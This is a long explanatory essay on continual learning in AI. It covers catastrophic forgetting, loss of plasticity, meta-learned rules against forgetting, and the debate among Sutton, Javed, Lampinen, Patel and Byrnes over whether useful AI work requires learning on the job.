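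Developers can also give each task its own weights. In the example, they could freeze the weights at (1, 1) and add a weight v that acts on x₁ only during task B. Setting v = −2 solves B without affecting A. The model then grows with every task, and it needs a way to identify the current task. *Continual Learning Exam* describes more recent methods of this kind, which freeze a large pretrained network and train a small number of extra weights for each new task.

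### Networks that stop learning

A network that remembers everything may still become worse at learning anything new, which is called loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, published in *Nature*. They turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, into a long series of tasks for a six-layer network to learn one after another. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds of picture apart, such as cats and houses. It trained on 1,200 pictures, going through them 250 times, and then took a test on 200 new ones. The tasks did not get harder on average, so a falling score meant that the network was learning less well.

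With a good step size, the network reached up to 88% on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, it did about as well as, or worse than, the single-layer network that started afresh on each task. The pattern held across many network designs and training settings.

A second experiment used CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of picture. The researchers trained a network on five kinds, then added five more at a time, and compared it with a network trained from scratch on the same pictures. The earlier training helped at first, but after 40 kinds it became a handicap, and by the end accuracy was 5% lower than for the network trained from scratch. Forgetting could not explain the result, because the first network continued to train on all the old kinds.

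In the most severe failure, a simulated ant-shaped robot trained to walk using PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. When the friction of the floor changed every 2 million time steps, the robot adapted worse each time. Even when the friction stayed the same, its walking improved for about 3 million steps and then got much worse. After 20 million steps, it failed in every episode.

Dohare and colleagues found three changes in networks that had lost plasticity. First, many units had died. Each unit in these networks sums its weighted inputs and outputs the result if it is positive, and zero otherwise. If a unit outputs zero for every example, its gradient is also zero, so gradient descent cannot revive it. Up to 25% of the units died on a series of 800 tasks with scrambled digits. Second, the weights had grown, which tends to slow learning. Third, many of the remaining units had become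 redundant. These changes do not fully explain the loss of plasticity, because dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, made it worse without noticeably worsening any of the three.

The researchers' remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps adding fresh units. (Backpropagation is the standard way of calculating gradients.) Each update works as follows:

1. Take an ordinary gradient-descent step.
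2. Update the utility u of every unit: u ← 0.99u + 0.01 |h| Σ|w|, where h is the unit's output and the sum runs over its outgoing weights.
3. Find the unit with the lowest utility among those above a minimum age.
4. When a replacement is due, give that unit new random incoming weights and set its outgoing weights to zero.

The new unit initially has no effect on the network's output, and the minimum age gives it time to become useful. Replacements are rare, with about one every 200 updates in a layer of 512 units in the CIFAR-100 experiment.

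Continual backpropagation removed the loss of plasticity on CIFAR-100 and gave the best results over 5,000 tasks on ImageNet. When the floor's friction was constant, combining it with a mild pull of all weights towards zero kept the ant improving throughout the run. On ImageNet, that pull alone was enough to maintain plasticity. Sutton and his co-authors conclude that gradient-based networks can keep learning, apparently indefinitely, if their training keeps adding variety. At this scale, maintaining plasticity does not look especially hard.

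They did not test language models, because a systematic study would have required many training runs costing millions of dollars each. They also note that plasticity may not decline at all over a small number of tasks. On ImageNet, they did not test whether the network still recognised earlier pairs, so success there does not show that it had kept its old skills.

### Sutton and Javed's case for learning without end

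In July 2026, Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, the programmer John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. In *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, Constantin (2026) quotes Sutton calling current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient". Sutton wants new ideas and a thorough reworking instead of more adjustments.

Their main theoretical argument is the big world hypothesis. Javed's 2023 version, summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), holds that for many problems the world is orders of magnitude larger than the agent. One reason is that the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot hold complete models of each other. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations. An approximation that is good for the part of the world it is in now will be poor elsewhere, so it must keep learning as it moves. *To Retain or to Adapt?* describes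 this kind of learning as tracking the world instead of memorising it.

Javed and Sutton expect their hypothesis to hold even as computers get faster. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives one reason, which is that more computing power also lets agents sense the world in finer detail. It also describes a rival view, the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. If that is right, a rich enough training curriculum could converge on the process that generates reality, and an agent trained on it could be deployed without learning anything further.

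A model of how the world generally works would still not contain what a particular customer said this morning. Sutton gives a similar example: he cares what the investors in front of him are thinking, and he could not learn that from any synthetic data. This is a good reason to think that a system needs to take in new information after training, but a weaker reason to think that its weights have to change, because the stored state in the update rule can change instead.

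Javed accepts that some information can stay in the context, but he thinks the weights must change too. He describes people who lose the sense of where their body is and at first can't walk. Over two or three years, they learn to walk again by watching their feet. Written notes seem unlikely to replace those years of practice, but it is unclear how much learning to walk has in common with learning office work.

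Javed told Sequoia Capital that the obstacle is "absolutely an algorithmic gap". Updating a whole model on a single new example damages much of what it knew. Training on large batches of data from many users reduces the problem, but someone teaching a personal copy of a model has only a single stream of experience.

Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable" and proposes two measures. One is to give every weight its own learned step size. Most step sizes would be tiny, so a new example would change only a few weights. The other is to keep proposing new units and testing whether they help, as continual backpropagation does. *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, describes a system that combines learned step sizes with a process that constantly creates new abstractions.

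Separate step sizes would help in the two-weight example, but only if the model had them from the start. Suppose w₁ learns very slowly and w₂ learns fast. Training on A then ends near (0, 2) instead of (1, 1). Long training on B moves the weights to about (−1, 2), where the loss on A is 1 instead of 4. If the developer slows down w₁ only after training on A, the model only forgets more slowly. Similarly, Javed thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch instead of adding these algorithms to an existing one, because the model has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge.

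Forming new concepts is another problem. Javed says the ability to build abstractions from experience and plan with them is "totally missing" from current systems. Sutton thinks the field has no real example yet of a system that learns a model of the world and then plans with it, though he allows there may be an odd exception.

Sutton and Javed's position only partly supports the argument for a delay. They agree that current training leaves out something important, but they do not expect adding it to take generations. Sutton hopes for "massively superior" continual deep learning within the next couple of years. Javed expects results on this path to get worse before they get better, and thinks the large companies are too committed to their products to pursue it. If he is right, how long it takes will depend as much on who works on the problem as on how hard it is. But these are forecasts,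 and the experiments behind them used small networks.

### Lampinen's objection

Lampinen agrees that people are still better than AI at continual learning, but thinks the field spent years on what turned out to be the wrong problems. Researchers studied small networks, sometimes with only a few layers, on many separate tasks. Forgetting is much less severe in large networks, especially pretrained ones. Wider networks forget less partly because the gradients for different tasks are sparser and closer to perpendicular, so a training step for one task interferes less with another. In the two-weight example, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) would not interfere at all, because each would change a different weight.

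Some apparent forgetting is also reversible. Studies that Lampinen cites found that when a network's performance on an old task has collapsed, its earlier layers often still contain the information for that task. Most of the damage is in the final layers, and retraining those can restore the skill fairly easily.

His best evidence is that language models are normally trained in stages on very different data. This would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in the one before or left it unable to learn. The evidence is convincing for a handful of large, carefully prepared stages, but much less so for a model that changes its weights every day for years, which would be closer to the thousands of tasks on which Dohare and colleagues found the problem.

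Lampinen also mentions an argument that loss of plasticity comes from artificially sharp boundaries between tasks. The ant is evidence against this, because it stopped learning even when the floor never changed, although its changing behaviour did alter the data it learned from. The results on network size support him more. On the scrambled digits, larger networks lost less plasticity, but even those with 10,000 units per layer lost some.

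The two sides discuss different kinds of normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network. Lampinen lists layer normalisation, which uses only the current example, among the remedies. Dohare and colleagues found that another kind, which uses statistics collected over many examples, made the loss of plasticity worse. Both sides agree that keeping the weights small helps.

Lampinen sees cumulative learning as the remaining challenge. A mathematician who knows hundreds of concepts learns the next one faster and may come to understand the old ones better. Language models have trained on a huge number of tasks, but they do not reliably learn a new field as efficiently as that much training would suggest. They can often learn a new task in context, but there is no general method for carrying what they learned into later work.

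He sees two possibilities. Combining existing methods may be enough. The model would write notes, look them up when needed, and later train on them. The obstacle would then largely be the cost and difficulty of updating weights often, or differently for each user. The other possibility is that something more basic may have to change. Current models have a sharp boundary between learning in context and learning in the weights, whereas the connections between brain cells change on every timescale from milliseconds to a lifetime.

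Lampinen adds that continual learning is not obviously necessary for any particular goal. A mathematician may learn a new field more efficiently than a language model, but the model can still make discoveries in it. So even if he is right about what AI lacks, AI may not need it to do important work.

### Learning a rule for not forgetting

Sutton and Javed want a system to learn how to learn without forgetting. Irie and colleagues have done this on a small scale, with the outer and inner loops of meta-learning. Their network changes some of its own weights as it reads examples. Let W_A be those weights after it has read the examples of task A, and W_AB the weights after A and then B. The outer loop adjusts the starting weights to minimise

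−log p(A; W_A) − log p(B; W_AB) − log p(A; W_AB),

where p is the probability that the network gives to the right answer on a test picture from the task. The last term penalises forgetting A. Ordinary gradient descent on B has nothing like it.

Without that term, the network learned a learning rule that made it forget. After reading examples of handwritten characters, it classified new ones with 97.6% accuracy. After it then read examples from a set of colour photographs, its accuracy on the characters fell to 22.9%, close to the 20% expected from guessing among five answers. With the term, its accuracy on the characters was 98.3% before the photographs and 98.2% after them, and it did no worse on the photographs. During training without the term, forgetting increased as the network got better at learning. A general ability to learn quickly therefore does not include the ability to retain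 what was learned.

In one case, later learning improved an earlier skill. The network had never trained on MNIST digits or on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. Its accuracy on the digits was 75.4% after it read examples of them, and rose to 81.5% after it also read examples of the photographs.

On the harder version of Split-MNIST, where elastic weight consolidation scored 19.8%, the learned rule reached 84.3% without storing any old examples. The next best method in the comparison, also meta-learned, scored 79.0%. To get this result, the researchers trained the network further on sequences of five tasks using handwritten characters, and chose the version that did best on held-out digits.

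These experiments were very small by the standards of language models. The part of the network that changes itself had two layers, and the longest training run took about a day on a single graphics processor. The network usually saw 15 examples of each kind of picture. Training it to remember more tasks also adds terms to the objective, which has three terms for two tasks, six for three tasks and 15 for five tasks.

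The learned rule did not work well beyond the conditions it was trained on. A network trained on sequences of up to three tasks averaged 70.1% accuracy on four tasks when it learned them separately, but 50.9% when it learned them one after another. A version trained with five examples of each class fell from 74.6% to 65.5% on the harder Split-MNIST test when it was given 15.

Irie and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the varied text used to train language models may already contain something like their objective. Training on a long document that introduces one subject, moves on to another and then returns to the first would reward a model for remembering. When they built their method on top of a large pretrained vision network, it scored 68.3% and 61.5% on simplified versions of two standard tests. Methods that keep such a network frozen and learn only small additional inputs for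 it scored between 81% and 88% on the full, harder versions.

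## Whether open-ended work requires learning on the job

Lampinen doubts the first premise of the argument, because AI may not need continual learning to do important work. Patel argues for that premise in a June 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast. He says people are useful at work less for their raw intelligence than for their ability to build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements with practice. He had spent more than a hundred hours building language model tools for his show, to rewrite automatic transcripts, pick out clips to post and help him draft essays. He rated the results five out of ten, though these are short tasks with text as both input and output, which should suit a language model. His human editors became very good by noticing for themselves what worked with the audience and what he liked, without anyone having to build them a practice course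 for each part of the job.

He concluded that models without this ability could do many subtasks tolerably but could not work as employees. He thought that if AI progress had stopped that summer, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would have disappeared.

Patel claims that doing open-ended work well depends on improvements that build up over months, and that a model can't get these from notes. This is stronger than the claim that open-ended work requires learning on the job, which is trivially true if reading one document counts as learning.

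His own experience supports only part of this. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model the result, its suggestions for the next one were good. The model could learn his taste from a handful of corrections, but it lost what it had learned when the session ended.

### The saxophone example

Patel's best-known example is meant to show why notes, the obvious remedy, fall short. A child learns the saxophone by blowing into it, listening and adjusting. Suppose instead that a teacher sends each pupil away at her first mistake and writes down what went wrong. The next pupil, who has never played either, reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker. Patel argues that this will not work, however good the instructions become, and that a model starting a new session with a file of notes is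 like the next pupil. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, from August 2026, he adds that even an endless queue of beginners writing to one another could never produce a text that lets the next one play well at the first attempt.

He also complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, often undid improvements he had worked out with it earlier in a long session. When its context window filled up, it compressed the session into a summary that left out the reasons for those improvements. He expected summaries to do worse outside software, where less of the work is text.

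In *Why Dwarkesh Is Wrong About AGI*, the writer Daniel Miessler (2025) thinks Patel was simply using the tools badly. He points out that built-in memory features already keep a user's preferences between sessions, and that heavy users spend a hundred hours on these tools every week or two. Mowshowitz suggests that Patel could start each session with paragraphs he had rewritten, and that a comment in the program could explain why an optimisation is there. Both fixes should work, at least in part. The model had already picked up Patel's style from rewritten paragraphs, so the same paragraphs should help again the next day.

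Mowshowitz answers the saxophone example by saying that, given enough attempts, he could write a program that makes a robot play the instrument. He probably could, but this replaces the pupil with a machine built for the purpose. A better objection is that the pupils in the example are all beginners. A language model comes to a new workplace already able to write, program and summarise. It is more like a professional saxophonist sitting in with an unfamiliar band, who would benefit greatly from a page about how the band plays.

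The saxophone example also assumes that the notes contain only advice. A context window can hold the attempts themselves, with their results, and the small transformers learned to fit a line from raw examples without any instructions. A summary omits most of the examples. In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel describes the hope that a long enough window could hold a new employee's entire first six months. He doubts this would scale, and thinks people learn partly by compressing what they have seen. So the example is convincing for a skill that the model doesn't have, that nobody can put into words, and that takes more experience to learn than the window can hold.

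### Practice environments and generalisation

*Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds an argument from what AI companies buy. Patel argues that paying for training environments that teach models Excel is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI is not close if they won't. The essay quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who compares this spending to the expert systems of earlier decades, programs that applied rules taken from human experts. Companies now pay doctors and scientists to write out examples of their reasoning, and train models to imitate those examples.

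These purchases can be very specific. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (Dwarkesh Podcast, June 2026), Patel mentions advertisements for specialists who convert old documents into polished Word files. He estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, and that the model then attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times. A person hears and reads about 200 million tokens during childhood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions, at least 50,000 times as many.

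Commenters on the Dwarkesh Podcast website thought the purchases were weak evidence. One suggested that OpenAI might be hiring Wall Street staff to write training data for specialised products, which would be little guide to its general approach. Another thought that practice in enough different environments might teach a model to learn. One could test this by measuring whether models trained in more environments pick up unfamiliar tasks faster, without further training. Kirsch and colleagues found this effect in small transformers.

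Companies also have an economic reason to buy such environments, since teaching a model Excel once is cheaper than having every customer's copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools. The purchases do show that models can't yet learn these skills cheaply on the job, but a company might buy the environments even if its models were fairly good learners.

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, told Patel in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* that models generalise "dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. He suspects that companies choose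 training tasks with benchmarks in mind. Together with poor generalisation, this would explain why models do well on tests but make odd mistakes in use, such as introducing a second bug while fixing the first, then bringing back the first while fixing the second.

Sutskever notes that people learn mathematics and programming well, although both are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them, as it might have for seeing and walking. He infers that people have a better way of learning than language models do. People also know far less than these models and make up for it by learning continually. A teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours can tell at once how well they are driving, without waiting for an examiner's score.

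Larger models need less data, but size alone would not close the gap. Patel's calculation uses a formula that DeepMind fitted to the loss of language models with N weights trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

When a developer splits a computing budget optimally between model size and data, the loss terms for the two are similar. An infinitely large model would eliminate the size term, so the data term could grow to about 1.8 times its value without raising the loss. With β at about 0.28, the amount of training data, D, could then shrink by a factor of 1.8^(1/0.28), or about eight. Patel estimates this reduction at roughly tenfold, and the gap in data efficiency between models and people at a factor of thousands to millions.

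All these comparisons are about training, and models learn from far less within a session, as Patel's essay-writing shows. Poor generalisation in training matters for the premise when a job needs a skill that training didn't cover and the context can't supply. It is also less of a handicap in original work than Sutskever's analogy suggests. In 2026 an AI system solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours (Patel 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*). A model trained heavily in one subject can evidently do new work in it, at least when somebody else has stated the problem.

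### How much training can cover in advance

Most jobs have a lot in common with other jobs. Trenton Bricken of Anthropic argued on Patel's podcast that white-collar work could be automated within five years even if progress stalled, because companies can easily collect data on each kind of task. Mowshowitz adds that most hours of office work involve nothing very individual. He points out that people need long preparation too. An American doctor goes through college, four years of medical school and years of residency before working independently.

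By June 2026 Patel had accepted much of this. Common tasks come up so often, he wrote, that a company can afford very wasteful training by spreading the cost over billions of sessions. He thought the question of how much work remains that no one can train for in advance was more about particular jobs than about AI research. Bank tellers and travel agents did work so predictable that much of it was automated long before modern AI. By contrast, a biologist he met at a dinner has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looks like one. An AI researcher there replied that this is a textbook problem for machine learning. Patel answered that each laboratory prepares its slides in its own way, and that it isn't worth building a training pipeline for one laboratory's slides and another for its next small task.

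How much of the skill in a job is local matters less than how many of the job's tasks require local knowledge. If only a few do, a model can leave those to a person and do the rest. But a model that lacks local knowledge can finish almost nothing without help when nearly every decision depends on it, even if 90% of the skill involved is common to the whole profession.

Training in advance also requires practice that can be repeated. A developer can give a thousand agents identical copies of a program to repair, but can't run an election or a lawsuit a thousand times with one decision changed. The result of an election or lawsuit may also take months or years, and it depends on other people. Patel concludes that a model would have to learn such work from scarce real experience. However, models are trained on accounts of far more trials and campaigns than any lawyer or politician has read about,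 and it is unclear how much of the skill they can learn from those accounts.

### Other reasons for slow adoption

Patel argues that if models were as capable as people, companies would already be using them everywhere. A model could read all of a firm's messages and documents in minutes, and hiring another copy of one that had proved itself would carry little risk. He borrows Byrnes's comparison to skilled immigrants, who fit into a new economy quickly, without waiting for it to reorganise around them. He dismisses the usual explanation for limited adoption, that new technology always spreads slowly, as "cope".

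But something other than a failure to learn may be holding models back. One reader observed that an agent can be very useful and still not reliable enough to work alone. The reader also pointed out that Claude would be much less useful to programmers through an ordinary chat window than through Claude Code, which took serious engineering to build. Other professions may not yet have a comparable harness. Price matters too. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest models available, is already too expensive to be worth using for many tasks. Unreliability is a lack of ability, so Patel may be right that slow adoption reflects what models can't do, but the ability they lack need not be learning on the job.

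### Three jobs

Comparing a model that fails at a job with a skilled person on their first day can help show whether the job requires learning. If the newcomer would succeed, the model's failure isn't due to a lack of experience in that job. If the newcomer would succeed only with a page of notes, the model needs information. The job requires learning in Patel's sense only if the newcomer would need weeks of practice and correction even with good notes.

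Preparing a small company's taxes needs little unwritten knowledge. In Patel's version of the task, an AI system goes through emails and orders, chases missing invoices, decides which costs are business expenses, asks the owner about doubtful cases and files the form. An accountant can do this for a new client, because the law is public and most of what is particular to the client is in documents or can be learned by asking the owner one question. Months with the same client would therefore add little, and a model that fails at the task needs better training. Patel himself blamed training for models' struggles with such work in 2025. An attempt might last two hours before anybody could score it, and there was little data on using a computer through its screen. A year later he added that websites block the thousands of automated attempts that training needs, so developers have to build copies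 of the sites. Mowshowitz replies that trainers can check most steps of a tax return separately. He also doesn't think human accountants set a high standard, since those at a prestigious firm once left out his city tax.

Software engineering is an intermediate case. The code, the tests and much of the discussion are text, but engineers also have to know how the parts of an organisation fit together and what tends to go wrong there. In a 2025 reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast page, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt observed that models working alone could not match people who had three hours for a programming task. He attributed this to the models' poor performance as agents or general confusion. A person can't build up months of experience in three hours, so missing experience was probably not the main cause. Kan and colleagues rank OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra first on a benchmark of 206 professional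 tasks but call it bad at software engineering. Its main rivals also have fixed weights, so fixed weights can't explain its particular weakness.

According to Patel, Anthropic reported that Claude "led" more than 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent three months inside Anthropic and found that progress on well-specified tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. It attributed most of the increase to AI. This rise is more likely due to better models than to learning on the job, since Anthropic started using a much stronger model internally in February. The conditions were favourable, because Anthropic's staff know the model well and can prepare its tasks. Even so, Claude took on a large share of the work at a real organisation although its weights were fixed.

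A video editor needs the most unwritten knowledge of the three. Patel wants one who after six months understands his taste, his channel and his audience. A talented newcomer would still need many rounds of correction, and neither side could write down most of what the newcomer learned from them. Patel said in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (November 2026) that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor. This is one employer's judgement, and a limited context window could also explain the failure. By his figures, an hour of video takes up about a million tokens, enough to fill the context window of a model such as Kimi K3. Such a model can't see half a year of episodes at once, let alone learn from them. Greenblatt thought that a little extra training on Patel's material would handle the podcast tasks Patel had described, though he allowed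 that learning might well be the obstacle there. If it is, the extra training would itself be a form of learning on the job.

### Models on real office work

The research organisation Epoch AI has tested models on work its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The tasks require gathering context and using tools, and reviewers apply the same standards as for human work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the scoring criteria on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November, including the newer versions of those two, met the standard for employees.

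These results show a real gap between benchmark scores and performance on office work, but an average score does not show what causes it. Unlike Epoch's employees, a model has no experience of the organisation. It might lose points because it lacks information about an unwritten house style, or because it can't detect that a chart looks bad. Giving the same tasks to skilled freelancers on their first day would help separate these causes. If the freelancers also met about 65% of the criteria, lack of experience at Epoch could explain most of the gap. If they met 95%, the models must lack something else.

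Hong and colleagues give three reasons why benchmarks make models look better than they are at real jobs. Many benchmarks compare models with earlier models instead of with people, many include only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test. The last reason matches the example of Sutskever's first student. None of the three depends on whether a model can learn on the job.

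In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), Ethan Mollick, who studies AI at the Wharton School, describes Claude Fable 5.2 as almost as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He finds that its remaining weaknesses are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors. His standard leaves out most actual jobs, because they also involve other people and the physical world. A model could therefore fall short in many jobs even if it remembered everything it was taught.

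### Where the premise holds

The premise is most convincing for work where nearly every decision depends on someone's unwritten taste or an organisation's habits, such as editing for a particular channel. It is also plausible for work where real-world results come slowly and nobody can repeat the attempt, such as building a business. Many other jobs, which seem to include much of software engineering, require some local learning that notes or examples could probably provide. The premise fails for long, difficult tasks that have a goal people can state and progress they can check. Mathematical proofs are the clearest example, and tax returns are probably another.

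It matters a great deal whether success in AI research can be checked, as it can in a mathematical proof. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* responds to the worry about collecting training data for every job by proposing to automate AI research first. The automated researchers would then find a way of learning that needs far less data. In December 2025 Patel found it very implausible that systems without a child's ability to learn could do this. By November 2026 he had changed his mind, because AI research, like mathematics, offers many measurable goals, such as a lower loss on text the model has not seen. Cindy Wu, whose criticism he answers, objects that most of the difficulty lies in defining a measure that a system can't improve by cheating. If she is right, even AI research depends on judgement that is hard to train in advance, though a model might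 not have to learn it on the job.

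## Whether a system trained by imitation can become a continual learner

Pretraining teaches a language model to imitate text, often written by people who spent years learning their subject. A model that imitated them well enough might acquire their ability to learn as well as their knowledge. In March 2026 Byrnes, a research fellow at Astera, argued that imitation would not give a model this ability to learn. If he is right, longer context windows and better notes cannot supply it either.

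### Copying a learner with fixed weights

Byrnes's examples of continual learning are a person growing into an expert over twenty years and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself. Such a learner can start with almost no skill, find strategies that nobody showed it, and build on what it has already learned. He thinks much of the discussion about language models addresses a smaller problem, losing track of information. Notes would not be enough to turn a 15-year-old into a 35-year-old expert, nor would a context window, however long, turn GPT-2 into GPT-5.

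His argument, including what he added in the discussion that followed, has four premises:

1. People and programs of this kind learn by changing their own connections or weights, over millions of steps that build on one another.
2. A model trained to imitate such a learner has fixed weights when it runs, so it must reproduce the effect of all those changes in its internal activity.
3. Only a small part of such a process fits into a forward pass.
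4. Written notes do not make up the difference, because a reader who lacks the concepts cannot use them.

Byrnes illustrates this with a deep Q network, a program that learns video games by trial and error. Suppose developers train a transformer to predict each move a deep Q network makes as it learns the bat-and-ball game Breakout over a million steps. They then freeze the transformer's weights and let both programs play ten million more moves. The deep Q network can keep improving because its weights keep changing as it plays, but Byrnes doesn't expect the transformer to become far better than anything in its training data.

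An ideal imitator would become a continual learner. Solomonoff induction, a theoretical method that considers every possible program, would eventually settle on the deep Q network's program, including its rule for changing weights. But nobody can build a computer that runs Solomonoff induction. Training a transformer can only find the transformer that imitates the network most closely, and Byrnes thinks no transformer can come close to reproducing millions of updates that each depend on the last. The only practical way to find out where those updates lead is to carry them out, and a program that does so is doing more than imitating.

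Imitating a person at a fixed stage is much easier than imitating how that person learns. According to Byrnes, a language model can write like Joe today, or like Joe after a month of studying category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics. But it can't imitate the learning that takes Joe from one to the other, at least not in a way that would also work for a field missing from the training data.

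### What the argument leaves open

Byrnes accepts that learning in context can reproduce a few weight updates, which von Oswald and colleagues studied in 2022. A future model might therefore match what a group of geniuses could do in a minute, since people can't build many new concepts in a minute either. He does not say that language models are stupid or that they can't lead to superintelligence, and his argument does not depend on how much of a commercial model's ability comes from imitation and how much from reinforcement learning.

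A program that gathers new data and retrains the model on it in a loop would be a different case, because the learning would come from the loop, which changes the weights, and not from imitation. Byrnes expects that somebody will eventually invent a true continual learner and that it will look like this, with explicit code for updating weights. He doubts that a closed group of language models retrained on their own output would come up with useful new concepts, but he treats that as a separate question.

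In the discussion he defended two stronger claims. One is that no kind of meta-learning can produce a continual learner with fixed weights, even if the outer loop uses reinforcement learning. The other is that a model can use a set of concepts fluently only if nearly all of them are already in its weights. Because current products are trained with a good deal of reinforcement learning, these claims are more relevant to them than the original argument is.

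### Linear algebra without linear algebra

Byrnes often supports the claim about concepts with a thought experiment. A language model is trained on text that leaves out all of linear algebra and everything that depends on it. (Linear algebra is the study of vectors, which are lists of numbers, and matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one vector into another.) The model then gets one or more linear algebra textbooks in its context window. The question is whether it could answer tricky questions that the books don't cover and develop the subject further. Byrnes strongly predicts that it could not.

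His reason is that each concept is explained in terms of the others. A typical sentence in the book connects a row operation to an elementary matrix, and means nothing to a reader who knows neither. A student in the same position would need weeks or months, but her brain would change as she read, so a sentence she couldn't follow in the first week would make sense in the fourth. Her notes would help her because her brain had changed too. Before she started, she couldn't have understood them any more than she could the textbook.

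The prediction is about understanding, which is harder to test than following instructions. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix stretches or shrinks without turning it off its line. A model can check whether (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) just by following the textbook's rule for multiplication: 2×1 + 1×1 = 3 and 1×1 + 2×1 = 3. The result, (3, 3), is three times the original vector, so (1, 1) is an eigenvector. A model that could do arithmetic could probably do this by writing out each step.

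Now suppose the question is whether every 3-by-3 matrix of real numbers has a real eigenvector, and the answer isn't in the books. Every 3-by-3 matrix does have one, although some 2-by-2 matrices don't, such as a quarter turn, which changes the direction of every vector. The amounts by which a matrix stretches its eigenvectors are the solutions of an equation that comes from the determinant, a number calculated from the matrix. For a 3-by-3 matrix that equation is cubic, and a cubic equation always has at least one real solution. Byrnes expects a model to fail to find this argument, which requires connecting several concepts it met for the first time an hour ago.

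### The limit on serial steps

A transformer processes all the tokens in its context in parallel, but it goes through its layers in order. Each layer can use only what lower layers computed, for the current token or earlier ones. Layer 4 at token 72, for example, can't use what layer 7 computed at token 12, even though token 12 comes earlier.

Suppose a model has three layers, each of which can follow one arrow. The model reads the arrows A→D, D→B, B→F, F→C, C→G and G→E, and must name the letter six arrows from A, which is E.

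| Forward pass | Starts from | After layer 1 | After layer 2 | After layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A | D | B | F |
| Second, if the model wrote a filler word | A | D | B | F |
| Second, if the model wrote "F" | F | C | G | E |

The first pass runs out of layers at F. If the model then writes a word such as "well", the second pass gets no further. F exists only at the output of the top layer, where no layer of the next pass can reach it. If the model writes "F", that result becomes part of the input, and the second pass completes the chain. (Real transformers can take shortcuts on a puzzle like this by joining arrows in pairs, but not every calculation has a shortcut.)

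A model with L layers can do at most about L dependent steps without writing anything, and at most about L × T if it writes T tokens. For this reason, one of Byrnes's critics replied that reasoning in writing removes the limit. The critic thought a model could leave itself notes about where to look first the next time it encounters a similar bug, and that this would extend what models already do.

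Byrnes answered that the model's notes are only more text. He calls the books and notes together an "extended textbook", which the model has to read from scratch in every forward pass, with unchanged weights. In the arrow puzzle, "F" is enough because the model can already use a letter in the next pass. Writing "eigenvector" would pass on only a name, and the model would have to work out its meaning again. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits of information, while the internal result it replaces is a list of thousands of numbers.

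### Whether stored context can replace changed weights

The critic next replied that the model doesn't have to start afresh, because it can look up the stored internal results for earlier tokens. If the model has written a clear explanation of what a matrix is, the results stored at the final full stop could represent the whole idea. For the next forward pass, a changed store isn't much different from changed weights.

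The remaining difference is the layer at which an idea becomes available. Suppose a model has 60 layers and needs 10 of them to work out a new concept from its definition, and each concept builds on the one before. It then has the first concept at layer 10, the second at layer 20 and the sixth at layer 60, so it can't work out a seventh, however much text its context window holds. The concepts in a person's memory don't use up a fixed supply of layers in this way.

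A better explanation could change these numbers. If the model could restate each concept so that it took only two layers to absorb, it could build 30 concepts on top of one another. It might also skip some of the earlier concepts, as a good teacher does, by describing an eigenvector as an arrow that stays on its own line, which requires no knowledge of determinants. Byrnes doesn't believe any text could do this well enough for linear algebra. His critic thought such a text might well exist for a model of the near future, but was a little less sure by the end of the discussion.

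The critic also conceded that current models are bad at this and that pretraining might not teach it. Reinforcement learning could teach it by rewarding models that write explanations suited to their own early layers, detect when they haven't understood something, and try another passage. As practice tasks get longer, the reward for learning within a single attempt grows. The critic expected the process to be messy and very inefficient, but pointed out that people's progress in linear algebra was also messy and inefficient.

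Another participant argued that eight hours of programming involves at least some learning, and that ten years earlier Byrnes would have said a forward pass couldn't imitate an expert doing it. Byrnes replied that the work need not involve any learning. The Pile, a public collection of training text, contains about two billion lines of code, which would take a person about a hundred years to read without sleeping. Somebody who had read all that, he argued, could do an eight-hour task by recombining what they knew, just as anyone can, without learning anything, imagine a fuzzy pink microphone falling into a stadium full of rabbits.

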